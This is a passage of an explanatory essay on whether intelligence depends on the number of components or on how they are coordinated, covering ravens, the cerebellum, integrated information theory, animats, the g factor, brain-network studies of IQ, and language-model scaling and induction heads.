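*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) tested abilities other than self-control, using eight hand-raised ravens and fifteen tasks adapted from a test for apes. The young ravens performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans in judging quantities and causes, learning from a demonstration, communicating, and following what an experimenter was looking at or trying to do. They had difficulty with some other tasks, and eight birds from four sets of parents are a small sample.

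Neuron counts can also be high for reasons unrelated to cognition. In 2023, Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron numbers for dinosaurs from their skulls and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) reply in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that neuron numbers in birds and mammals evolve with body mass. A very large animal could therefore have many neurons without being exceptionally intelligent.

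### Many copies of one circuit

The cerebellum's wiring may explain why so many neurons contribute so little to solving new problems. Nearly all of them are granule cells, tiny neurons with only about four inputs each. A granule cell sends its signal along a thin fibre that passes through the branches of many Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry signals out of the cerebellum's surface layer. Fibres from the brainstem also reach the Purkinje cells, and many neuroscientists think these fibres signal errors and so adjust the synapses between granule and Purkinje cells. The cerebellum repeats this circuit across its surface with little variation. Each copy sends its results mostly to the rest of the brain and has little direct influence on the other copies.

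In the cortex, most neurons excite other cortical neurons, and long fibres connect distant areas in both directions. A signal from the eyes can reach areas involved in memory or speech, which send signals back that change how visual neurons respond. The cerebellum is closer to an aggregate, although neighbouring modules share inputs and many connect to the cortex in loops.

The cerebellum is strong evidence that the number of neurons doesn't determine intelligence, but it leaves open whether the number of connections does. A typical cortical neuron has thousands of inputs, so the cortex probably has more synapses than the cerebellum. People who think size determines intelligence can therefore reasonably object that neurons are the wrong parts to count.

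### Life without a cerebellum

A few people are born with almost no cerebellum. Some accounts describe them as entirely normal, which *Small but Mighty*, a 2024 review of misunderstandings about the cerebellum, calls a "neuromyth". Every well-studied case included both motor problems, such as late walking and slurred speech, and cognitive ones, such as late language, low intelligence or poor results at school. More severe malformations generally go with worse outcomes. Even so, some people with hardly any cerebellum learn to walk and talk, with perhaps a fifth of the usual number of neurons in their brains. If the number of neurons determined intelligence, having so few should do far more damage.

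These cases are hard to interpret, however. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a 2022 study that followed one patient over time, reports that many people with the condition die and that data on survivors are sparse and inconsistent. Researchers are therefore mostly studying survivors, who may have milder cases. Patients also usually have small remnants of the cerebellum, and a brain that develops without a cerebellum may learn to do some of its work elsewhere.

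The cerebellum contributes to thought. Damage to it in adults can impair planning and language, and children whose cerebellum is injured early, for example through preterm birth or treatment for a tumour, often have lasting cognitive problems. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues note that the cerebellum forms loops with the entire cortex, including the prefrontal areas behind the forehead, which are important for planning. Those areas expanded during primate evolution together with the parts of the cerebellum connected to them. This would be expected if the cerebellum refines what the cortex does, in thinking as well as in movement. Its neurons would then contribute to intelligence because they work with the cortex, and a cerebellum on its own would not be intelligent.

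### Phi

Giulio Tononi, who helped devise the measure of neural complexity in 1994, thinks the difference between the cortex and the cerebellum is integration. His integrated information theory is about consciousness, not intelligence, and in *Consciousness* (2015) he and Christof Koch write that the theory takes no position on what experience is for. But its central quantity, phi, is relevant here because it measures how far a system works as a single whole.

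The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains a simple version in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). Take a system whose parts update one another in steps, and divide it into two groups, A and B. Keep B's starting state fixed, choose A's at random, and measure the entropy of B's next state. The result, written $EI(A \to B)$, shows how strongly A influences B. Then do the same in the other direction and add the two:

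$$\Phi(A,B) = EI(A \to B) + EI(B \to A).$$

The same calculation applies to every possible division of the system. Phi is the value at the weakest division, where the least information crosses relative to the size of the smaller group. Without that adjustment for size, the weakest division would often separate one part from the rest.

Unlike the entropy measure of integration, phi is zero for two unconnected pairs of copied bits, because a cut between the pairs breaks no connection. It is also zero for two thermometers that only share a room, because warming one by hand doesn't change the other.

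The number of possible divisions roughly doubles with each added part, so calculating phi for a brain this way is infeasible, and Tononi has to argue from the wiring instead. In a reply that Aaronson quotes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he writes that the cerebellum lacks sideways connections between its basic modules, which makes it poorly suited to integrating information. He adds that removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, while removing the cortex eliminates it.

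### A network that does very little

Aaronson accepts that phi may be a decent rule of thumb for finding the brain regions associated with consciousness. He objects that a system can have an enormous phi while doing nothing remarkable. His main example is a system that uses a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at the same number of points. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the polynomial is 3 + 2*x*, and its values at 1 and 2 are 5 and 7. CDs and DVDs use this kind of calculation so that scratched discs can still be read. A disc could store 5, 7, 9 and 11, the values at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a player could recover the original two numbers from any two of those values.

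Aaronson does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. This makes every group of outputs depend on every group of inputs as strongly as possible. After a small change to avoid an ambiguity in the definition of phi, he shows that the system's phi is half its total information content. With about 10<sup>14</sup> numbers, which he thinks existing computers could handle, its phi would exceed any plausible value for the human brain.

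Aaronson argues that a real circuit could be this integrated even though a physical gate has only a few wires. His example is an expander graph, a network in which each node has only a few connections, perhaps three, but any moderately sized group of nodes connects to an even larger group on the other side, so dividing the network requires cutting many wires. Each node can be an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. He doesn't calculate phi for such a circuit, but is confident that somebody could build one with a very large value.

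Engineers can make an expander by connecting the gates at random, which is close to what the critical-mass view recommends. The resulting network can have a huge number of components, no short description and a great deal of integration, but it only computes whether various sets of bits contain an odd number of 1s.

Tononi accepted the example and replied that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. A grid of a million gates has 1,000 rows, and a cut down the middle breaks about one connection per row, so phi grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. In a single line of gates, cutting one connection separates the two halves, so phi stays tiny however long the line is, and on his theory the line is not conscious.

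He defended this partly by pointing out that science often overturns common sense, as when people learned that the Earth orbits the Sun. He also appealed to the experience of looking at a blank wall, in which every point is visibly above, below or beside others. He thought a grid of mechanisms in the brain creates that experience of space. Aaronson answered that a rope looks structured too, yet under the theory a line of gates is not conscious. He compared the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice, which people would replace rather than believe. He also thought Tononi's use of the cerebellum was inconsistent. If people cannot rely on common sense to conclude that a grid is unconscious, they cannot rely on it for the cerebellum either, which might have experiences of its own that nobody can report.

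The grid is not intelligent, whether or not it has experiences. It solves no problems beyond its fixed calculation, and Tononi's defence concerns only experience. A system can therefore be highly integrated without being intelligent. The cortex is probably more integrated than the cerebellum, but integration alone can't explain why the cortex reasons better. If it could, a large enough grid would reason better than the cortex.

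### Creatures that evolve in a computer

Intelligence may need integration even if integration isn't enough for it. Researchers have explored this with animats, simulated creatures controlled by very small networks. *Integrated Information and State Differentiation* describes animats with sensors that take input only from the outside world, motors that act on it, and internal elements that communicate only with other elements. A program, rather than the researchers, designs the network over many generations by mutating it, scoring each animat on a task, and making those with high scores more likely to reproduce.

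Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) reported the pattern in the title of their paper, *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*. Tononi and Koch describe animats that evolved for 60,000 generations to get through mazes, and say that the better adapted ones consistently had higher integrated information. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* (2013), the animats had to cross randomly generated mazes as quickly as possible. This paper claims only that the minimum complexity found at each level of fitness rises with fitness, so some animats may be more complex than their performance requires.

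Other animats played a game like *Tetris*, in which they had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014) varied the complexity of the game. According to Albantakis and Tononi's summary in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015), harder games that required more memory led to networks with higher phi. These outperformed modular networks and networks in which signals travel in only one direction. Albantakis and Tononi explain that integrated networks have an advantage because they can fit more mechanisms into the same number of elements and connections.

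But integration was not always necessary. Some of Albantakis and Tononi's animats adapted perfectly to their task within 30,000 generations, even though they had separate modules and a phi of exactly zero. Phi also varied with the animats' surroundings. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020), animats evolved in groups of various sizes, and phi was among the highest in medium-sized groups. It was significantly lower in the two set-ups where an animat's score did not depend on its interactions with others.

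Catching blocks is much simpler than general intelligence, and Tononi and Koch, who support the theory, took part in several of these experiments. Still, the results suggest a link between integration and ability. The program selected animats for their scores, not for phi, yet integration increased when a task required memory or reactions to other animats, and when the network had few elements to spare. In the grid, by contrast, integration comes directly from the wiring and serves no task.

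If the main advantage of integration is that it requires fewer elements, a creature with more elements might do equally well with a separate module for each function. Animals can't easily add neurons, which take up space and use a lot of energy. Engineers may be able to add cheap hardware, so an intelligent machine might need less integration than a brain.

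## Brain networks and differences in human intelligence

Animats that evolved more integrated networks often did better at hard games. Neuroscientists have looked for a similar pattern in people by scanning thousands of brains and comparing each person's brain network with their scores on mental tests. These studies mostly try to predict *g*, a statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Independent processes can produce *g*, and so can a unified system, so its existence alone doesn't show that intelligence requires integration.

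### The general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, *g*, in 1904, after noticing that scores on quite different tests are positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means it doesn't help predict the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in one score that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%. Spearman treated each score as the sum of *g*, which contributes to every test, and a specific factor, which contributes to only one. Later researchers kept *g* but added factors for groups of related tests, such as verbal or spatial tests.

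According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Test scores are also stable. In *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*, Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024) cite a study in which people's test scores at ages 11 and 77 had a correlation of 0.63.

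A large general factor is less surprising than it sounds. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by a statistician, points out that any set of positively correlated measurements must algebraically have one. In its analysis of ten features of various cars, the main factor was essentially the car's size. In a thousand simulations with random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. Researchers therefore need to explain why mental tests correlate positively.

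### Thomson's dice

Spearman had a stricter argument for a general factor. If a single factor causes all the correlations between tests, then the numbers in any two columns of a table of those correlations have a constant ratio. Spearman found roughly this pattern, called a hierarchy, in real test scores, and thought that only a general factor could produce it.

Thomson (1916) produced the same pattern with dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*. Each die stood for an independent factor, and a boy's score on a test was the total of the dice that counted towards it. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one of the ten tests each. The other 36 counted towards several tests, but never more than five, so no factor was common to all ten.

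Thomson and his students threw the full set once for each of 36 imaginary boys, 5,220 dice in all, and then applied Spearman's check to the scores. A result near 1 was supposed to reveal a general factor. The check gave 1.04, and a stricter version gave 1.01. Thomson also worked out the correlations for ten tests that did share 19 dice. These differed from the correlations in his arrangement by only 0.016 on average, so an experimenter would have needed more than a thousand subjects to tell the two apart.

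Thomson had chosen his arrangement by hand. In later work he let each test draw its elements at random, and the hierarchy appeared without anyone planning it. The calculation is short, and Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, goes through it. Suppose that the mind has $N$ independent elements of equal importance, and that two tests draw on fractions $p$ and $q$ of them. They will share about $pqN$ elements. The correlation between two such totals is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' sizes:

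$$r \approx \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}} = \sqrt{pq}.$$

If there are 1,000 elements and one test uses 30% of them (300) while another uses 40% (400), the two tests share about 120 elements, so their expected correlation is 120/√(300 × 400), or about 0.35.

Because $\sqrt{pq}$ equals $\sqrt{p}$ times $\sqrt{q}$, each test contributes one fixed multiplier to all its correlations. The 300-element test therefore correlates with any other test about 0.87 times as strongly as the 400-element test does. Spearman took this constant ratio as the sign of a single cause.

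The dice are an aggregate with zero bits of integration, so *g* alone can't prove that the mind is a unified system. It also can't prove that the mind isn't one. Thomson warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, and *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that correlations cannot distinguish his model from one with real factors.

Tredoux's first objection to Thomson's model is that an element that can raise the score on any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed what he claimed to explain. This is partly a dispute over terms, since the elements are still independent of one another. The second objection is stronger. Hard problems have steps that depend on earlier steps, so something has to divide the problem up, stop all the elements from working on the same part, and combine the results. Tredoux calls this "orchestration", and adding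 up dice involves none of it. Thomson's model can therefore explain why people's scores on two tests are correlated, but not how people solve the problems on those tests.

Positive correlations can also arise in other ways. In the mutualism model, which *Bridging Brain and Cognition* describes, abilities such as vocabulary and reasoning start out only weakly correlated and strengthen each other as a child develops. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences in human intelligence test performance* applies Thomson's idea to the brain. It proposes that groups of brain regions form temporary coalitions for each task, and because the coalitions overlap, any two tasks use some of the same regions. Test scores are consistent with all of these accounts, so researchers need brain data to choose between them.

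### Network Neuroscience Theory

Because scanners cannot follow individual neurons across a living brain, researchers divide it into a few hundred regions, treat these as the nodes of a network, and estimate the strength of the connection between each pair. For a structural network, they use diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves along bundles of nerve fibres. For a functional network, they use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, and count two regions as connected if their activity rises and falls together.

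The psychologist Aron Barbey's Network Neuroscience Theory attributes *g* to the organization of this whole network rather than to any one region. According to the theory, an intelligent brain can easily move between overall patterns of activity, called states. Recalling a familiar fact requires only states within easy reach, while solving a new problem requires the brain to assemble an unfamiliar combination, which takes it into states that are harder to reach. Among the theories that neuroscientists have tested on large numbers of people, this one is closest to the claim that intelligence depends on coordination.

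Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues (2026), in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, tested it on 831 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans and test results. Barbey was the senior author. The team combined each person's structural and functional scans into one model, which estimated how much information each physical connection could carry. They tried to predict *g* from the model and checked the results on 145 people from a separate study.

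The researchers tested four predictions, one of which was that *g* involves many networks. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, reports that models using connections across the whole brain predicted scores more accurately than models restricted to a single network. This fits the theory, but a model with more connections also has more information, so whole-brain models would probably do better under many other theories too.

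Another prediction was that *g* relies on weak connections over long distances. These connections need less energy to maintain than strong ones, and the brain can adjust them more easily. In people with higher scores, the weak connections that predicted *g* spanned longer distances, while the strong ones tended to be short. *Weak but influential* (Wang, 2025) also found that one type of weak connection, mainly between visual or motor areas and the limbic areas involved in emotion and memory, had a disproportionately large effect on predictions of cognitive ability.

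The team also predicted that *g* depends on regions with high modal controllability. This measure estimates how well a push to one region can move the whole brain into states that are hard to reach, assuming the push spreads along the brain's connections. Higher *g* scores were associated with higher modal controllability in areas for vision and for executive functions such as planning.

Finally, as the researchers expected, people with higher scores had more strongly small-world networks (tightly clustered, but with short paths).

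All four results therefore agreed with the theory, but they are correlations. Petrova notes that years of intellectual work might change a brain's wiring rather than the other way round.

### Nine measures that predicted almost nothing

*Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked* (Molloy, Taxali and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the whole network. The team analyzed functional scans of 5,937 children aged 9 and 10, then repeated the analysis on 847 adults. According to *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026), the team calculated nine whole-brain measures, including small-worldness and global efficiency.

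Global efficiency is high when there is a short path between most pairs of regions. If $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between regions $i$ and $j$, and there are $n$ regions, then

$$E = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}.$$

In a chain of three regions, A–B–C, with each link of length 1, A and C are two steps apart, so the efficiency is the average of the inverse distances 1, 1 and ½, or 0.83. A direct link between A and C raises it to 1. It also raises the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a region's neighbours that are linked. B's coefficient rises from 0 to 1 because its two neighbours, A and C, are now linked.

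None of the nine measures had a meaningful relationship with *g*, and combining all of them hardly helped. Measures of individual regions did much better, and 15 of the 16 had a statistically significant relationship with *g* among the children. The best was within-module degree, which is how strongly a region connects to the rest of its module, a group of regions with many connections among themselves.

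The direction of this relationship varied by brain region. In the temporal poles (at the front of the temporal lobes) and the cerebellum, higher within-module degree was associated with higher scores. In the striatum (deep in the brain) and parts of the temporal cortex, it was associated with lower scores. This may explain why the whole-brain measures failed, since averaging over all regions can cancel out opposite effects.

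A model that used all of the more than 87,000 connections predicted *g* best. The regional measures had 36–39% of its predictive power. Much of the information about *g* is therefore in which regions connect to which, and summarizing the whole network with a single number loses nearly all of it.

The conflict with Wilcox and colleagues over small-worldness more likely comes from what each team measured than from differences between their participants. Molloy's adults also came from the Human Connectome Project, whose main release has only 1,206 participants. If both teams drew on that release, at least 472 people must have been in both studies.

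Metzen and colleagues had already found little support for the whole-brain measures. They analysed functional scans of more than 2,000 people from four separate datasets, all processed in the same way. Neither global efficiency nor small-worldness was significantly related to *g* in any dataset. The clustering coefficient was related to *g* in two datasets, but only for some of the scans and with correlations of about 0.1.

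Their regional results were no more reliable. For each dataset, they identified the regions whose efficiency or clustering predicted *g*, and no region appeared in the efficiency results for all four. Even two scans of the same people had at most 7% of these regions in common. When the team used the efficiency of the regions from one dataset to predict *g* in another, they succeeded in one of twelve attempts. This is a good reason to doubt any map of "intelligent" regions that comes from a single sample. It doesn't directly contradict Molloy and colleagues, because Metzen's team did not test within-module degree and had far fewer people.

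Metzen and colleagues trace the idea that intelligent brains are globally efficient to a much smaller study of 19 people, in which those with higher IQs had shorter paths in their brain networks. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant. A real correlation of 0.1 would usually be missed, and any significant result would be several times too large. Later studies of 29, 54 and 1,096 people found no relationship between intelligence and global efficiency.

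### Control and flexibility

*Structural and dynamic functional controllability* (Ng, Feusner and Hawco, 2026) compared modal controllability with average controllability, which estimates how well input to a region moves the brain into easily reached states. Under Network Neuroscience Theory, modal controllability should matter more for solving new problems and average controllability more for using knowledge. The study tested this in 945 adults from the Human Connectome Project, using both structural and functional networks.

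The two controllability measures predicted both kinds of ability about equally well. Neither did clearly better than node strength, the total strength of a region's connections. In the functional networks, node strength's correlation with each controllability measure was above 0.9 in absolute value. Under the standard formula, a region's modal controllability depends only on the sum of its squared connection strengths, and regions with weak connections score highest.

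The results therefore leave it unclear whether "control" adds anything to a simpler description. The 2026 test of the theory also looks a little weaker than four successes out of four, because if modal controllability mostly reflects weak connections, the findings on weak connections and on control may partly be the same finding. Still, Ng and colleagues did not measure mental effort, so they did not test the central idea that harder thinking requires harder transitions between states.

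*Higher general intelligence is associated with stable, efficient, and typical dynamic functional brain connectivity patterns* (Ng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 950 people from the same project, tracked how functional networks changed from moment to moment. People with higher *g* tended to hold certain states stably. They made small changes when moving between similar states and large ones between dissimilar states, and their patterns were closer to the group average. Flexibility in this sense differs from constant rearrangement, which would probably be a sign of poor coordination.

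### Wiring and brain size

The largest study of physical connections gives whole-brain measures more support. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, mapped the structural networks of 38,824 people aged 26 to 84 from three British cohorts. They estimated connections by counting streamlines (the paths that a computer traces along bundles of fibres), by measuring how strongly the movement of water in the tissue favours one direction, and by measuring how freely the water moves overall. Healthy fibres tend to guide water along their length and restrict its movement in other directions.

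Global efficiency, average connection strength and clustering were all significantly related to *g*. For streamline counts, the typical standardized effect was 0.18, so someone one standard deviation above average on the measure would score just under 3 IQ points higher. Between 40% and 53% of individual connections, depending on the measure, were also significantly related to *g*. These connections were spread over the whole brain, and most joined different lobes on the same side.

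The team then weighted all 818 connections by their relationship with *g*, added them up, and used the totals to predict scores for 18,642 people whose data they had set aside. The table compares these predictions with brain volume and Metzen's whole-brain measures.

| Measure | Correlation with *g* | Share of differences accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Total brain volume | about 0.3 | about 9% |
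| Streamline counts, all 818 connections | 0.26 | about 7% |
| Water movement, all 818 connections | 0.13 to 0.18 | 2 to 3% |
| Clustering, functional scans at rest | 0.01 to 0.11 | about 1% at most |
| Global efficiency, functional scans at rest | −0.05 to 0.10 | about 1% at most |
| Small-worldness, functional scans at rest | −0.01 to 0.08 | under 1% |

Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain volume and intelligence among adults, while *A deep learning based approach identifies regions more relevant than resting‐state networks* cites a meta-analysis in which volume accounted for roughly 10% of the variance in IQ. By these estimates, brain volume predicts test scores at least as well as the best measure of brain wiring in the table.

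Streamline counts depend heavily on brain size. Their correlation with brain volume was 0.80, because the computer traces more paths in a larger brain. When Buchanan and colleagues adjusted for the volume of each region, the average effect per region fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They suggest that long-range wiring may be one way a larger brain contributes to intelligence, so the adjustment could remove part of a real effect. The measures of water movement had almost no relationship with brain volume and still predicted *g*, though less well. The quality of the connections therefore seems to matter a little, apart from brain size.

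The correlation between brain size and IQ is weak evidence that component count matters more than coordination. A correlation of 0.3 leaves about 91% of the variance in IQ unexplained, and a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score only 4 or 5 points above average.

The comparison is also biased against wiring. A scanner measures a brain's volume very accurately but its network only roughly. Metzen and colleagues divided the cortex into 360 regions, each containing about 45 million neurons on average, and their data include nothing about the connections within a region. Noise in the scans also pulls correlations towards zero. Finally, Metzen's figures for the network measures are adjusted for brain volume, so they leave out any predictive power that wiring shares with size, while the figure for size includes it.

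### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for different quantities. In a structural network, a short path is a route along which signals could travel. In a functional network, it is a chain of regions whose activity is correlated, and two regions can be correlated simply because a third drives both. Global efficiency can therefore predict *g* in Buchanan's structural networks but not in Molloy's functional ones without either team being wrong. Wilcox and colleagues measured a hybrid of structural and functional networks, which may be why they found an effect of small-worldness that Molloy's team did not.

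What people do in the scanner also matters. Most of these studies scanned people at rest, lying still and thinking about nothing in particular. Two people's networks could look much the same at rest but differ when both people try to solve a problem. Thiele (2022) describes a proposal that performing tasks amplifies the relationship between people's brains and their abilities.

Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing*, scanned 67 people while they took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of choosing the missing piece of a pattern. The participation coefficient of several frontal and parietal regions significantly predicted scores, but the total number of a region's connections did not. The coefficient measures how widely a region spreads its connections across different modules, so a region with a high coefficient could help to coordinate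 those modules. In four of the regions, the coefficient's correlation with scores was between 0.41 and 0.48, far higher than any correlation in the resting studies.

The coordination view predicts this kind of result, and it comes from people who were reasoning at the time. But with 67 participants and 200 regions to search, only large correlations could pass the statistical test, so the true correlations are probably smaller. The researchers describe the evidence for Network Neuroscience Theory as limited, and their results fit an older theory just as well, in which communication between frontal and parietal regions matters most. A study with thousands of people taking the test in the scanner could settle much of this.

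### What everyone in the scanner shares

Even a perfect study of this kind would not show whether coordination makes intelligence possible, because a trait must vary to correlate with anything. Every working car has wheels, so a survey of working cars would find no correlation between having wheels and top speed, even though a car without wheels would not move.

Every healthy person in these studies had a cortex, long fibres between its areas and a roughly small-world network. When small-worldness fails to predict *g*, this shows only that slight differences in it between people matter little. A human brain with no such organization might not be able to think at all. Findings about brain size need the same caution. People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher, but human brains all share one plan, whereas elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, arranged differently.

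*g* depends on differences between people. If everyone had an identical brain and an identical upbringing, nobody would be consistently better at mental tests than anyone else, and *g* would disappear, although each person could solve as many new problems as before. Conversely, Thomson's dice produce a *g* even though they can't solve anything.

Researchers narrow the variation further when they choose participants. Participants in three of Metzen's four datasets had above-average intelligence, with mean IQs of about 115 in two of them, and the studies generally excluded people with neurological illnesses, whose wiring may differ most from the norm. Buchanan and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis. When they removed participants with conditions such as stroke or dementia, the relationships between *g* and the whole-brain measures weakened by up to 7% in the largest cohort and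 up to 28% in a cohort of people in their seventies.

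## Language models of different sizes and designs

Engineers can change a language model's number of parameters, architecture and training separately, so they can run experiments that would be impossible on human brains. The results of these experiments are the best evidence for the scaling view, and they also show how much that view depends on learning.

### The case for size

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its successes), argued in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Many chess researchers tried to program in experts' understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on massive search. Go, speech recognition and computer vision later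 followed the same pattern. Sutton called the lesson bitter because building in knowledge usually helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later holds back progress.

Sutton's essay recommended two general methods, search and learning, and both are procedures for finding good arrangements. A faster computer, for example, plays no better chess without a search program. Some readers nevertheless take the essay to mean that only size matters.

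A year later, researchers at OpenAI put numbers on the benefits of size. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, the loss follows a simple formula:

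$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, and multiplying them by ten reduces it by about 16%. For 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten for the correct token. The loss fell in a similarly regular way with more data and more computing power.

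The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. With the number of parameters held roughly constant, a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrow ones. This is good evidence that the number of components can matter more than the details of their arrangement, though it is a little weaker than it sounds because loss falls so slowly as parameters are added. By the same formula, a model needs nearly 50% more parameters to lower its loss by 3%.

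Parameter count alone is also a poor guide to a model's performance, which depends on the amount of training data too. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens, although both took about the same amount of computing to train.

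### Random wiring that works

Another result from 2019 seems to support the critical-mass idea even more strongly. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues had a program connect a network's nodes at random, then trained the network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Networks made with their best random wiring method averaged 79.0% accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard human-designed network that needs about the same amount of computing, scored 77.1%. Different random networks made with the same method scored almost the same.

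The simulated fly, by contrast, lost most of its ability when researchers rewired its network at random. The main difference is that nobody trained the fly's network after rewiring it, whereas Xie and colleagues trained theirs on more than a million labelled photographs. Training can evidently make up for a lot of disorder in the wiring.

Much of the image network was also designed rather than random. Every node performed the same kind of operation, which detects small patterns throughout the image. Signals flowed only from input to output through a fixed series of stages, each working on a coarser version of the picture than the one before. People had learned over decades that these features suit images. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that they had moved the design effort from individual networks to the program that generates them.

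Without training, none of these networks does anything useful. An untrained language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss is about 10.8 whether it has a million parameters or a trillion. The scaling laws describe only trained networks, and they support the claim that size and training together produce ability.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues found a partial exception in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020). They left the connection strengths of a large image network at their random starting values, searched for a set of connections to keep, and removed the rest. The remaining network performed as well as a smaller one trained in the usual way. A large random network therefore already contains useful arrangements of its parts. But finding one took labelled photographs and an algorithm much like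 ordinary training, so the search is itself a form of learning. The result also suggests that size helps partly because it gives training more arrangements to choose from.

### Two heads that work together

Researchers can sometimes see how training has arranged a model's parts. Most current language models are Transformers or close relatives. A Transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in a text, and each layer adds to these numbers. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes how well every earlier token matches some pattern, then copies information from the best matches.

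In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out how two such heads can continue a repeated phrase. Suppose a story mentions Petra Novak once and later repeats "Petra", and each name is a single token. In the first layer, one head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the list for "Novak" records that "Petra" came just before. In the second layer, another head compares the latest token, "Petra", with these records. It finds the match at "Novak" and copies that name, which makes "Novak" more likely to come next.

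Neither head can do this alone, because the second head needs the first head's records to find a match, and those records affect the prediction only through the second head. The heads are fully coordinated: they divide the task, work in the right order and combine their results. Nobody programmed them to do this. Both start with random numbers, which training adjusts until the second head can use what the first produces. The circuit works even for names that never appeared in the training data, because it only has to detect a match.

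Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed models through training and found that these pairs form in a short period early on, when the models also abruptly become better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. Models with only one layer did not show this abrupt improvement, but they did when the researchers changed the design so that a head could match on a token and its predecessor together. Removing the heads from small trained models took away much of the benefit they got from earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the pairs form at the same time as the improvement.

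The one-layer models also show how much larger a network may need to be when size has to make up for arrangement. *One-layer Transformers Fail to Solve the Induction Heads Task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer can do this task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer network that does it. Adding enough heads to the single layer would work in principle, but for long texts the network would be too large to build.

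### Designs that scale at different rates

Kaplan and colleagues had already found an exception to the claim that design hardly matters. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as Transformers did, but fell behind later in the passage, where good predictions depend on more of the earlier text. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten designs at many sizes. The designs improved at different rates as they grew, so the best design at one size was not always the best at another.

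The topic is still active because attention takes a lot of computation. Every token has to be compared with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Newer designs compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state, as LSTMs do, and many engineers now build hybrids that combine such layers with some attention. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) tested one compressed design in models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters. In the smaller models, it predicted ordinary text better than a Transformer. But compressed designs were still worse than the Transformer at finding exact details from earlier in the text, while a hybrid came close to it.

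A model that stores its input in a state with a fixed number of bits can't hold every number in a long telephone directory, and adding parameters elsewhere in the network doesn't change that. A model with attention can go back to the entry itself. The two designs differ in which parts can influence which others, and this affects how well they do tasks that depend on that influence, such as looking up a number.

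Another 2025 paper compared the growth curves directly. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) fitted the loss to a curve of the form

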